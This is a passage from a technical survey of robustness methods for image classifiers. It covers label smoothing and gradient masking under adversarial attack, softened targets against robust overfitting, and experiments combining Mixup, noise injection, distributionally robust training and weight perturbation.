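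Mosbach and colleagues used an MNIST setup very similar to that of Shafahi and colleagues. Both used a squeezing strength of 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.5, and accuracy under a 40-step attack was 70.6% in the Mosbach study and 72.44% in the Shafahi study. Mosbach and colleagues did not attack Shafahi's networks, but accuracy there would probably also have fallen sharply under more restarts.

The two studies also differ on the shape of the loss. Shafahi and colleagues plotted it around eight CIFAR-10 images along two random directions and saw no sign of many small peaks. Mosbach and colleagues made similar plots for their own networks and found distorted surfaces with many local maxima. A smooth plot is weak evidence of a smooth loss, since two random directions cover very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

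Logit pairing, the main proposal of Kannan and colleagues, trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. They reported that accuracy on ImageNet under attack rose from 1.5% to 27.9% when each image was paired with its attacked version. According to Mosbach and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of such a network to 0.6%. Mosbach and colleagues got better results with this version on MNIST, where it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about as much as adversarial training. However, it needs attacked images during training, so it doesn't avoid the main burden of adversarial training. Pairing only unaltered images does, but accuracy then fell from 62.4% to 4.1%.

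#### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a large CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing (α = 0.9) and no noise. Its logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 after ordinary training. The smoothed network's range spans about 0.78, close to the logit gap of 0.75 that minimizes the smoothed loss. All the attacks in the table had a perturbation limit of 8/255.

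| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| One step | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD with a new target class at each restart | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD on an ordinary network, images reused | 8.15% | 85.15% |

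Label smoothing does better than adversarial training in every comparison in the first four rows and worse in all the later ones. The results for adversarial training barely change across all the direct attacks, as expected if those attacks come close to the true maximum.

Even the results that favour smoothing call for caution, because accuracy under attack rose from 64.01% to 74.83% when the attack took twice as many steps of half the size. Smaller steps should normally follow the loss more closely and reduce accuracy at least as much. Fu and colleagues explain that large steps can carry the attack past regions where the gradient is misleading.

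The last row is the clearest evidence of gradient masking. Images made using only an ordinary network's gradients fooled the smoothed network far more often than a 20-step attack on the smoothed network itself. Images that could fool it therefore existed, but its own gradients did not lead the attack to them. In the study by Shafahi and colleagues, smoothing did well against images made by attacking another network, but that network was adversarially trained, and the smoothed network had also trained with noise.

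The two studies also got different results for label smoothing without noise. It had no effect against PGD on MNIST in one study but appeared to work very well on CIFAR-10 in the other. The studies used different datasets, networks and attack settings, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

Fu and colleagues still recommend smoothing where a low level of defence is enough, because it takes little computation and keeps accuracy on unaltered images high. The last row of their results counts against this advice, because it shows that an attacker could succeed without any knowledge of the smoothed network.

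#### Negative smoothing

Privacy research gives another reason to doubt the explanation based on small logits. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) studied attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network. They found that ordinary smoothing made these attacks easier and negative smoothing made them harder. With α = −0.05 and 530 people to recognise, the target is about 1.05 for the labelled person and slightly below zero for everyone else. The negative α reverses the sign of the penalty on logit gaps, so training rewards large gaps.

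They also tested adversarial attacks on the same networks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular answer, chosen at random. The table gives the attacks' success rates on one network with a perturbation limit of 8/255, so lower numbers suggest greater robustness.

| Smoothing α | Untargeted, one step | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
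|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.09% | 100.00% | 92.42% |
| 0 | 96.09% | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| −0.05 | 13.38% | 13.94% | 98.52% |

Struppek and colleagues conclude that negative smoothing makes networks more robust, but the results in the last column contradict this. A successful targeted attack also produces a wrong answer, except in the rare case where the random target is the right person. A harmful change within the limit therefore existed for about 98% of images, and the untargeted attack missed most of them. In five of the six networks they trained with negative smoothing, the targeted attack succeeded more often than the untargeted one, although its task is harder.

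Very large logit gaps would explain this. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss on the correct class, and the slope of that loss approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. In the two-class model, the slope is 0.269 at a margin of 1 but about 0.000000002 at a margin of 20. A gradient that small can be rounded to zero. A targeted attack instead tries to lower the loss on the target class, which is steep as long as the network gives that class a low probability. Struppek and colleagues did not test this explanation.

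Positive and negative label smoothing change the logit gap in opposite directions, but each made some attacks succeed less often. A lower success rate under a fixed attack is therefore not evidence that smaller logits make a network robust.

### Robust overfitting and inherited labels

Softened labels are more useful inside adversarial training than as a replacement for it. They mainly address robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network version with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that several standard forms of regularisation did no better than early stopping.

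Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the labels. Adversarial training changes the image but keeps the original label. If the change makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, the right target for the new image might be 90% cat and 10% dog, yet the network still trains on 100% cat. For a group of such images, this is equivalent to mislabeling a tenth of them.

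They derive a lower bound on this hidden label noise for an attack that uses the true class probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels among N examples is at least

(ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(log(2/δ)/(2N))

q is the average true probability of the recorded labels, so it equals 1 if every image is unambiguous. L limits how fast the probability of the recorded class can change, and σₘ and σ_M are that probability's smallest and largest curvatures near the image. For small attacks and large datasets the first term dominates, so label noise should grow with attack size and image ambiguity. The bound assumes that the probability curves upwards in every direction, which can't be true at an image where it peaks, so the result is better read as an illustration than as a guarantee for real photographs.

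The experimental results match both predictions. Robust overfitting weakened when the training attacks were smaller, and when Dong and colleagues kept only the images that a group of networks classified most confidently. In another test, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the original labels, and trained a network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted when the attacks were large, but Gaussian noise caused no overfitting, even at a size of 80/255.

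They also trained for much longer than usual. In a fairly large network, robust test error rose and then began to fall again after about 1,000 passes over the data. Ordinary training shows this pattern mainly when many labels are wrong, which supports their explanation.

The evidence is still indirect. Adversarial changes differ from random noise in more than their effect on the labels, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the cause. The theory also requires an attacked image to have a different true label distribution, even if people can't see the change. That is plausible if the true label depends on fine patterns that people overlook, but not if human judgement defines it.

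### Better targets for attacked images

If inherited labels are the problem, a better target should reduce the overfitting. Dong and colleagues use the predictions of a network that has already gone through adversarial training. They divide its logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, then blend the result with the original label:

target = λ × (the first network's softened prediction) + (1 − λ) × (one-hot label)

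A temperature above 1 makes a prediction less confident. With T = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is the recorded one and λ = 0.8, the target becomes 0.61, 0.25 and 0.15. At an infinite temperature the prediction is uniform, so the formula becomes ordinary label smoothing with α = λ. A finite temperature keeps the second class more probable than the third.

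Dong and colleagues choose the T and λ that make the blended predictions best fit the labels of attacked images in a validation set. For CIFAR-10, these were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Target | Best | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot label | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
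| CIFAR-10 | Blend, chosen T and λ | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot label | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blend, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blend, chosen T and λ | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |

The blended targets almost eliminate robust overfitting on both datasets. The gain is much smaller for someone who already stops training early, about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at the best checkpoint also rose, from 82.67% to 84.26%. The method runs adversarial training twice, first to produce the targets and then to use them.

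#### Targets from the network being trained

Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, avoid the separate first network by taking the predictions from a copy of the network being trained, whose weights are a running average of that network's weights. They had observed that adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones, especially when they are wrong, and that their outputs change less under attack. A one-hot label pushes the network towards a confidence that robust networks don't normally have.

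Early in training the averaged network has learned little, so the temperature starts high and λ starts low. On CIFAR-10 the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 while λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95. If the averaged network gives a wrong class a higher probability than the recorded class, the method lowers λ for that image by the difference. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the averaged network gives 0.6 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the recorded one. Without the correction, the target would be 0.54 for the wrong class and 0.37 for the recorded one. Lowering λ to 0.6 changes these values to 0.36 and 0.58.

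On CIFAR-10, these targets raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% and the final accuracy from 43.19% to 47.18%. The gap between best and final accuracy, which indicates overfitting, shrank from 5.62 to 3.20 points but remained larger than with the method of Dong and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrank from 5.29 to 2.64 points.

The improvement from softened targets partly overlaps with that from other remedies. Wu and colleagues averaged the network's weights and trained it to tolerate small changes to them, which gave 50.72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Adding softened targets raised this to only 51.18%. On CIFAR-100, which has more similar classes, softened targets still added 1.14 points, raising accuracy from 27.36% to 28.50%.

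These gains are more credible than the earlier claims for smoothing alone because they were measured with AutoAttack, and one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Wu and colleagues note that mild uniform smoothing can help adversarial training, but heavy smoothing that ignores the image can make classes harder to distinguish and lead to gradient masking.

#### Why softer targets help

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* offers one explanation for the benefit, but researchers have not settled on it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a whole series of methods that soften the labels and says that a unified account of their success is still missing. It writes the loss of many of them as

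(1 − λ) × (cross-entropy with the recorded label) + λ × (KL divergence between the network and a teacher network)

with both networks receiving the attacked image. If the temperature is 1, the teacher is fixed and the divergence is measured from the teacher's prediction to the network's, this loss gives the same training gradients on an attacked image as cross-entropy with a blended target.

Softer labels may also make the optimisation easier. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proves that a soft label never increases, and may lower, a limit on how fast the adversarial loss can change. This matters most for single-step training against attacks that alter only a few pixels, where training is often unstable. The paper takes its soft labels from the network's past predictions or from its prediction on the unaltered image, and combines them with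 a loss that balances accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. Soft labels could make optimisation easier even if the original labels are correct, so this explanation could hold alongside the one based on label noise.

Other recent methods vary the amount of softening to find labels that suit each class or image better, whereas SPROUT searches for the softened labels that most increase the loss. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) examines whether smoothing some classes' labels more than others can distribute robustness more evenly among the classes. The reasoning is that a softer label guides the network less strongly, so adjusting the smoothing could balance the classes.

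*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead varies the amount of label smoothing by example. Difficult examples impair adversarial training, but removing them is not the best solution, and the paper finds uniform smoothing inadequate for them. It argues theoretically that smoothing should increase in proportion to an example's difficulty. A difficult image then stays in the training set with a less certain label, whereas an outlier penalty could reduce its weight to zero.

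## What happens when the methods are combined

If two methods have the same solution family, combining them should produce nothing that retuning one of them couldn't. Combining methods is therefore a test of equivalence, and Hanselle and colleagues call a combination redundant if retuning one of its methods reproduces the result. A combination that produces models that neither method can produce alone shows that the methods differ, but a combination that adds nothing doesn't show that they are equivalent, because one of them may have no effect.

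### Mixup in least squares

Mixup draws two training examples at random and trains on a blend of them:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

When Mixup blends a cat and a dog with λ = 0.7, the target is 70% cat and 30% dog. It draws λ from a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when a = 1. When a is small, most blends are nearly identical to one of the two examples. Unlike noise injection, Mixup fills the space between examples and pushes the model's predictions to change linearly from one to the other.

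For a linear model the prediction blends in the same proportions as the label, so the error on a blend is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)rⱼ, where rᵢ and rⱼ are the errors on the two examples. Its square is

λrᵢ² + (1 − λ)rⱼ² − λ(1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)²

Let c be the average of λ(1 − λ), which is 1/6 for a uniform λ and never more than 1/4. Averaging over all pairs gives the Mixup objective:

(1 − 2c) × (mean of r²) + 2c × (mean of r)²

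If the model has an intercept, ordinary least squares already makes the mean error zero, because shifting the intercept would remove any other mean. The least-squares solution therefore minimises both terms at once, so Mixup leaves it unchanged.

Adding noise after blending contributes the usual penalty σ²‖w‖₂². The mean error is still zero at the minimum, so dividing the objective by 1 − 2c leaves

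mean of r² + (σ² / (1 − 2c)) ‖w‖₂²

This is noise injection with the variance multiplied by 1.5 for a uniform λ and by at most 2 for any λ. The order matters because if each input receives its own noise before blending, the blend averages the noise and multiplies its variance by 1 − 2c. This cancels the increase, so the solution is the same as with noise alone at its original strength.

Adding Mixup to label smoothing has no effect on the solution. Smoothing multiplies the labels +1 and −1 by 1 − α, which gives another least-squares problem with an intercept, and Mixup doesn't change the solution of any such problem.

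Label smoothing and noise injection together can produce a solution that neither can produce alone. Because the least-squares solution is proportional to the labels, adding smoothing multiplies the noise solution by 1 − α. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1, noise multiplied the weights by 0.8 and 0.5. Adding smoothing with α = 0.2 reduces these factors to 0.64 and 0.4. Noise alone can't produce both factors, because the first requires a noise variance of 2.25 and the second requires 1.5. Smoothing alone can't either, because it always shrinks both weights by the same factor. Hanselle and colleagues prove that the combination gives a new solution whenever at least two uncorrelated directions in the data have different variances and both help to predict the label.

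Combining label smoothing with noise injection changes the weights, but smoothing again only rescales the scores. The classifier therefore makes the same predictions as with noise injection alone and has the same accuracy.

### When Mixup changes the solution

Mixup's redundancy depends on both the squared loss and the linear model, and Hanselle and colleagues give a small counterexample for each.

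The first case uses cross-entropy and eight examples with a single input, which is −1 for four of them and +1 for the other four. One of the four at −1 is positive, as are three of the four at +1. Ordinary logistic regression matches these shares exactly, with an intercept of 0 and a weight of log 3 = 1.099. When mixup blends examples from opposite sides, the blended inputs lie between −1 and +1, and their average target rises in a straight line from 1/4 to 3/4. The logistic curve bends away from that line, so at an input of 0.5 the model predicts 0.634, while the average target is 0.625. Mixup therefore gives a smaller weight, but only by about 1% (about 1.086 for a uniform λ).

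The second counterexample keeps the squared loss but lets the model use the square of the input. The data are the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the model is b + wx². Ordinary training fits all three points with b = 0 and w = 1. But blending the two outer points equally gives an input of 0 with a target of 1, while the recorded target at 0 is 0. With a uniform λ, the best Mixup solution is b = 0.35 and w = 0.70, which fits none of the recorded points exactly. A redundancy proved for linear least squares is therefore weak evidence of redundancy in neural networks, which are nonlinear and usually trained with cross-entropy.

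### A joint training procedure

To compare combinations in networks, Hanselle and colleagues built one procedure with four stages, each of which can be switched off:

1. Blend the examples in a batch with Mixup, add Gaussian noise to the inputs, or do both.
2. Change each input to raise its loss, using three PGD steps within an ℓ2 limit.
3. Keep the labels, smooth them or relax them.
4. Combine the losses in the batch by exponential tilting, towards either the high or the low losses.

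The paper calls the second stage Wasserstein DRO. Because each input has its own limit on how much the attack can change it, this stage is adversarial training with a short attack. The limits are very small. On CIFAR-10, the largest allows a change of less than one brightness level out of 255 per pixel value if the attack spreads the change evenly. The strongest noise in the first stage has an ℓ2 norm more than eight times that limit.

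The image experiments used a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Each of the five methods can be on or off, which gives 32 combinations, including ERM with all five off. Every combination had the same number of trial settings for the strengths of its methods.

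The paper compares three rules for choosing among the trained networks. The first uses accuracy on clean validation images. The second uses the three corruption groups not in the test, which simulates a user who expects corruption but doesn't know what kind. The third uses other images with the same kinds of corruption as the test. It is an oracle, because a user would rarely have labelled examples of the exact corruption they will face. The table gives the error on corrupted images under each rule, averaged over three repetitions of the search.

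| Method | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on other corruptions | Chosen on the same corruptions (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Exponential tilting | 26.0% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Noise injection | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Worst-case inputs | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Best single method, selected by the rule | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
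| Best combination, selected by the rule | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

When models are selected on other corruptions, training on worst-case inputs alone accounts for most of the improvement, and combining methods lowers the error by a further 1.9 points. When models are selected on clean images, the combination is barely better than ERM. Selecting for clean accuracy often picks a method that does little against corruption, even though training on worst-case inputs reaches 19.5% when tuned on the same clean images.

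The oracle is unrealistic as advice but useful for testing whether the methods are equivalent. If they were redundant, a single method could match the combination once it was retuned. Even when every method is tuned for the corruption in the test, the combination leads by 1.8 points. However, the search was coarse, with only eight settings for most combinations, and it excluded strengths that did badly on clean validation data. Stronger attacks in training might have narrowed the gap.

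Five repeated runs of a few fixed combinations had standard deviations of at most 0.4 points. Training on worst-case inputs alone gave an error of 20.0%, and adding noise reduced it to 18.2%. Adding label smoothing to those two left the error almost unchanged at 18.3%, while using all five methods reduced it to 16.2%. Each combination used its own strength settings, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the added method. More methods are not always better, since the lowest error in one full search came from combining only Mixup, worst-case inputs and label smoothing.

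Combining methods helped calibration more than accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. When networks were selected using other corruptions, the ECE was 15.9% for ERM, 10.1% for the selected single method and 2.4% for the selected combination. Networks were selected separately for each measure, so the one with an ECE of 2.4% may not be the one with an error of 14.8%.

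Hanselle and colleagues did not test any of these networks against attacks, so their results can't show whether a combination is more robust than adversarial training alone, or whether label smoothing would still mask the gradients, as it does when used alone.

### Preference models

The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between two replies from an AI assistant. A small network gives each reply a score s, and the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))). This is the logistic model of the running example, with the difference between the two scores in place of w·x. The network's inputs are fixed numerical summaries of the conversations, produced by a larger language model. Hanselle and colleagues trained the network on choices about helpfulness and tested it on choices about harmlessness.

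| Method | Error, chosen on helpfulness data | Error, chosen on harmlessness data (oracle) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Exponential tilting | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Label smoothing | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Label relaxation | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Worst-case inputs | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Noise injection | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Best single method, selected by the rule | 48.0% | 38.6% |
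| Best combination, selected by the rule | 47.4% | 32.1% |

ERM is barely more accurate than chance. Noise injection is now the best single method, ahead of training on worst-case inputs, but the noise was very heavy. Even at the weakest setting, the noise was about a third as long as the typical distance between two training inputs and more than ten times as long as the largest attack.

The combination leads by 6.5 points with oracle selection but by only 0.6 points with selection on helpfulness data. No method had improved the loss on the helpfulness validation data by more than 0.0001, so those data were almost no use for identifying the methods that later helped. This experiment has only one kind of shift, so it was not possible to select on other shifts, which was the more realistic rule in the image experiment.

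### Two pairs under image corruption

Mixup and worst-case inputs appeared together in every network that Hanselle and colleagues selected on other corruptions. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar pair. Its method, DRO-Augment, trains on blended examples and adds a penalty on the input gradient, which approximates the worst case to first order. The paper also applies the penalty to two variants of Mixup. Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal signals instead of its inputs, and NoisyMix also adds noise. The table shows the paper's results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

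| Training | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images | ECE, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 17.95% | 3.24% |
| Mixup | 77.96% | 16.69% | 20.95% |
| Mixup with penalty | 78.72% | 9.67% | 12.12% |
| Manifold Mixup | 75.38% | 11.41% | 12.12% |
| Manifold Mixup with penalty | 75.65% | 9.65% | 7.76% |
| NoisyMix | 90.50% | 10.97% | 10.67% |
| NoisyMix with penalty | 90.18% | 6.46% | 7.12% |

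The penalty changes accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point, but it improves calibration, lowering the ECE in every pair. On clean images, ordinary training is still much better calibrated than any of the combinations.

It is less certain that the penalty caused the improvement. In tests with a second network, Hu and colleagues varied the penalty's strength fifty-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.005. The ECE of Mixup on corrupted CIFAR-10 images stayed between 6.8% and 7.9%, compared with 12.4% without the penalty, although one would expect a much weaker penalty to have a weaker effect. All the runs used the same random seed, so the experiments can't rule out that some other difference between the runs caused the improvement. With very mild blending (a = 0.2), the penalty slightly worsened calibration on corrupted images, raising ECE from 10.1% to 11.0%. Hu and colleagues didn't test against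 attacks either.

Noise and label smoothing, the pair that reaches new weights in least squares, are the basis of *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing*. Heinonen, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2024) argue that a label should become less certain as its image becomes harder to recognise. They draw a level t between 0 and 1 for each noisy image and train on

x̃ = cos(πt/2) x + sin(πt/2) ξ

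where ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 and the pixel values also have variance 1. The smoothing share is the fraction of the altered image's variance that comes from noise, raised to a power k:

α = (sin²(πt/2))ᵏ

At the average level of t = 1/3 with k = 1, the noise makes up a quarter of the variance and α is 0.25. With ten classes, the recorded class gets a target probability of 0.775 and every other class gets 0.025. Other images receive blur instead of noise, with more smoothing for more blur, and some stay unaltered. The altered inputs and labels still come from one fixed distribution, so the ambiguity set has a single member. Unlike ordinary label smoothing used alongside noise, the smoothing here depends on the noise each image receives.

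The next table gives error rates with and without this treatment. Both versions used TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen standard change, such as a rotation, to each training image.

| Dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | Corrupted, without | Corrupted, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 4.0% | 12.1% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 36.9% | 28.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 33.8% | 32.2% | 70.4% | 59.2% |
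| ImageNet | 24.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% | 54.8% |

Seven of the 15 corruption types in these tests are forms of noise or blur, which favours a method that trains on noise and blur. On ImageNet, where a pretrained network was trained for only ten more passes over the data, nearly all the improvement came from three kinds of noise and one kind of blur. Error on each of the other 11 types changed by about two points or less. TinyImageNet, a smaller set of photographs in 200 classes, provides stronger evidence of a general benefit, because error fell by 9 to 16 points on every type.

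These experiments compare using noise, blur and smoothing together with using none of them, so they can't show how much the softened labels contribute. However, Heinonen and colleagues report better results when the labels lose certainty faster, which suggests the labels matter. They leave adversarial robustness to future work, and the earlier combinations of noise with smaller logits failed under stronger attacks.

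### Attacks, wrong labels and scarce data together

In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) tested a combined method, holistic robust training, against attacks. It has one parameter for each of three sources of error: ε limits the size of the attack on each test input, s is the share of training records that may be corrupted, and the KL radius ϱ allows for chance variation in a finite sample. Training minimises the worst-case loss over an ambiguity set, which contains every test distribution that these three errors could plausibly explain. With s = ϱ = 0, the method is ordinary adversarial training.

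Each training step first attacks the inputs in a batch with PGD. It then finds the weights on the attacked examples that maximize the weighted loss within the limits set by s and ϱ, and updates the network using those weights. For the four losses used earlier (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.0), with s = 0.1 and ϱ = 0, this moves a weight of 0.1 from the easiest example to the hardest and raises the weighted loss from 1.15 to 1.54. An outlier penalty moves weight in the opposite direction.

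Bennouna and colleagues prove that the training objective is at least as high as the test loss, for all settings of the network's parameters at once, with probability at least

1 − e^(−ϱn + O(1))

The guarantee holds only if the share of corrupted records is below s and the attack stays strictly inside its limit. The O(1) term doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it depends on the size of the input space, which is enormous for images.

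In the CIFAR-10 experiments, "scarce data" means training on a random quarter of the images, "wrong labels" means 10% of the training labels are false, and "attack" means ten PGD steps at test time within an ℓ2 limit of 0.1. Deep partition aggregation (DPA), a defence against corrupted training data, trains separate networks on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The table shows average test error.

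| Training | No problem | Attack | Scarce data, wrong labels | Scarce data, attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
| PGD training | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| DPA | 15.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| PGD training with DPA | 18.6% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Only s above zero | 9.8% | 40.8% | 25.3% | 43.9% | 50.6% |
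| Only ϱ above zero | 9.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Holistic robust training | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% |

Under all three problems, PGD training with DPA does worse than PGD training alone. A likely reason is that DPA divides data that are already scarce, so different methods can still interfere with each other. Holistic robust training has the lowest error in every column, although it ties with a restricted version of itself in two of them. These ties are unsurprising because the method includes the restricted versions as special cases and its settings are chosen on validation data.

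The fourth column of the table also complicates the usual division between worst-case and best-case rules. Setting only s above zero gives more weight to high losses, and therefore often to wrong labels, yet it lowers the error from 28.8% to 25.3%. Emphasising the highest loss may discourage the network from making very confident predictions, which produce a large loss when the label is wrong. Bennouna and colleagues did not test this explanation.

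Another explanation of robust overfitting doesn't involve wrong labels. Under a saddle-point assumption, which holds for convex losses but not necessarily for neural networks, the gap between training and test loss in adversarial training has two parts. One is the gap that ordinary training would have on the attacked data. The other is never negative and measures how far the network has adapted to the particular attacks used in training.

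Allowing for chance variation should then reduce the overfitting, and it did in an experiment with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and no wrong labels. With PGD training, the error under attack rose from 46.8% at its lowest to 53.9% at the end of training. With a positive ϱ, it rose only from 47.8% to 49.6%. Early stopping still gave a lower error, 46.9%, although Bennouna and colleagues argue that the best time to stop may be hard to find in practice. On this kind of network, the reweighting increased the time per pass over the data by less than 6%.

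## What the common formulation leaves undetermined

If each method is one choice of reference distribution, ambiguity set and disambiguation rule, it is tempting to conclude that they are all one method with different settings. Hanselle and colleagues don't go that far, since they find that the best choice depends on the task. The stronger claim needs three premises:

1. Every method of this kind fits the formula.
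2. Fitting the formula restricts how a method behaves.
3. Networks trained in practice solve the problem that the formula states.

If all three were true, the settings in the formula would be enough to predict how a trained network behaves.

### Methods that perturb the weights

The formula averages a loss over distributions of examples, so it covers only methods that alter the data. Some closely related methods alter the network's weights instead. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains on the highest loss near the current weights:

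minimise over θ: max L(θ + v), with v of ℓ2 length at most ρ

Here L is the average loss on the training examples. Random weight perturbation replaces the maximum with an average over Gaussian noise v. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the two as ways to prepare networks for analog chips, whose physical errors disturb the stored weights.

SAM and random weight perturbation use the same worst-case and average rules as adversarial training and noise injection, but they perturb the weights instead of the inputs, which can have very different effects. In linear least squares, adding noise v of variance σ² to the weights changes the prediction error from r to r + v·x, so the expected squared error is r² + σ²‖x‖₂². The extra term doesn't depend on the weights, so the solution stays the same. Adding the same noise to the inputs would give ridge regression.

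In a linear model with weights w, adding v to the weights has the same effect on the output as moving each input x by (v·x)w/‖w‖₂². But this movement depends on w, whereas the formula defines the ambiguity set independently of the model.

On CIFAR-100, SAM did better than every setting of random weight perturbation when the weight noise at test time was small, but did poorly when the noise was large. But with noise on the inputs, adversarial training did better than noise training only when the noise was large.

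A defender of the strong claim could widen the formula to cover changes to the weights, but the formula already excludes very little and would then exclude even less.

### Any training distribution fits

When the radius is zero, the set contains only the reference distribution, and the formula describes ordinary training on it. The reference can be any distribution of labelled images, so label smoothing fits the formula, but so does training with every image labelled "cat". Four of the eight methods in Hanselle and colleagues' table have one-member sets. We therefore can't predict anything about the network a method produces from the fact that the method fits the formula.

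Hanselle and colleagues defend the formula differently, arguing that it isolates the assumptions behind each method and makes methods easier to compare and combine. To write a method in this form, a user has to specify which errors to expect and how large they may be. To choose between the worst and best case, the user also has to decide whether the errors arise before or after training, the distinction that Blanchet and colleagues draw. These are good reasons to use the formula to classify methods, but they don't support the claim that the methods behave alike.

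Combining rules also requires choosing the order in which they apply. Suppose an adversary may change the input and training may correct the label. The loss is 0 if both or neither are changed, and 1 if only one is. If the label is set after the adversary's move, training can always bring the loss to 0. If the label is set first, the adversary can always raise the loss to 1.

### Worst-case training that leads back to ERM

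Even with a large ambiguity set and a worst-case rule, a method can behave like ERM. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues studied DRO with the KL divergence and similar measures, where the adversary can only reweight the examples.

The argument begins with a loss that counts errors, scoring 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The adversary gains equally from every misclassified example, so the worst-case error rate depends only on how many examples the classifier gets wrong. In a KL ball of radius 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case rate of 49.5%, and 20% becomes 66%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case rate. This ranking fails only when the adversary can put all the weight on misclassified examples, which at this radius requires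 an ordinary error rate of at least 61%.

Training usually minimizes cross-entropy instead of the number of errors. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for cross-entropy and many similar losses, under strong conditions. If the model can represent any function, the training distribution is known exactly and the divergence is smooth, then some solution of the worst-case problem makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution.

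With finite data and a limited model, the result is weaker. For a model with a single score, any point where the gradient of the worst-case objective is zero is also a point where the gradient of ERM with a steeper loss is zero. A steeper loss gives high-loss examples relatively more influence. The resulting classifier can differ from that of ERM with the original loss, but mainly by being more sensitive to outliers.

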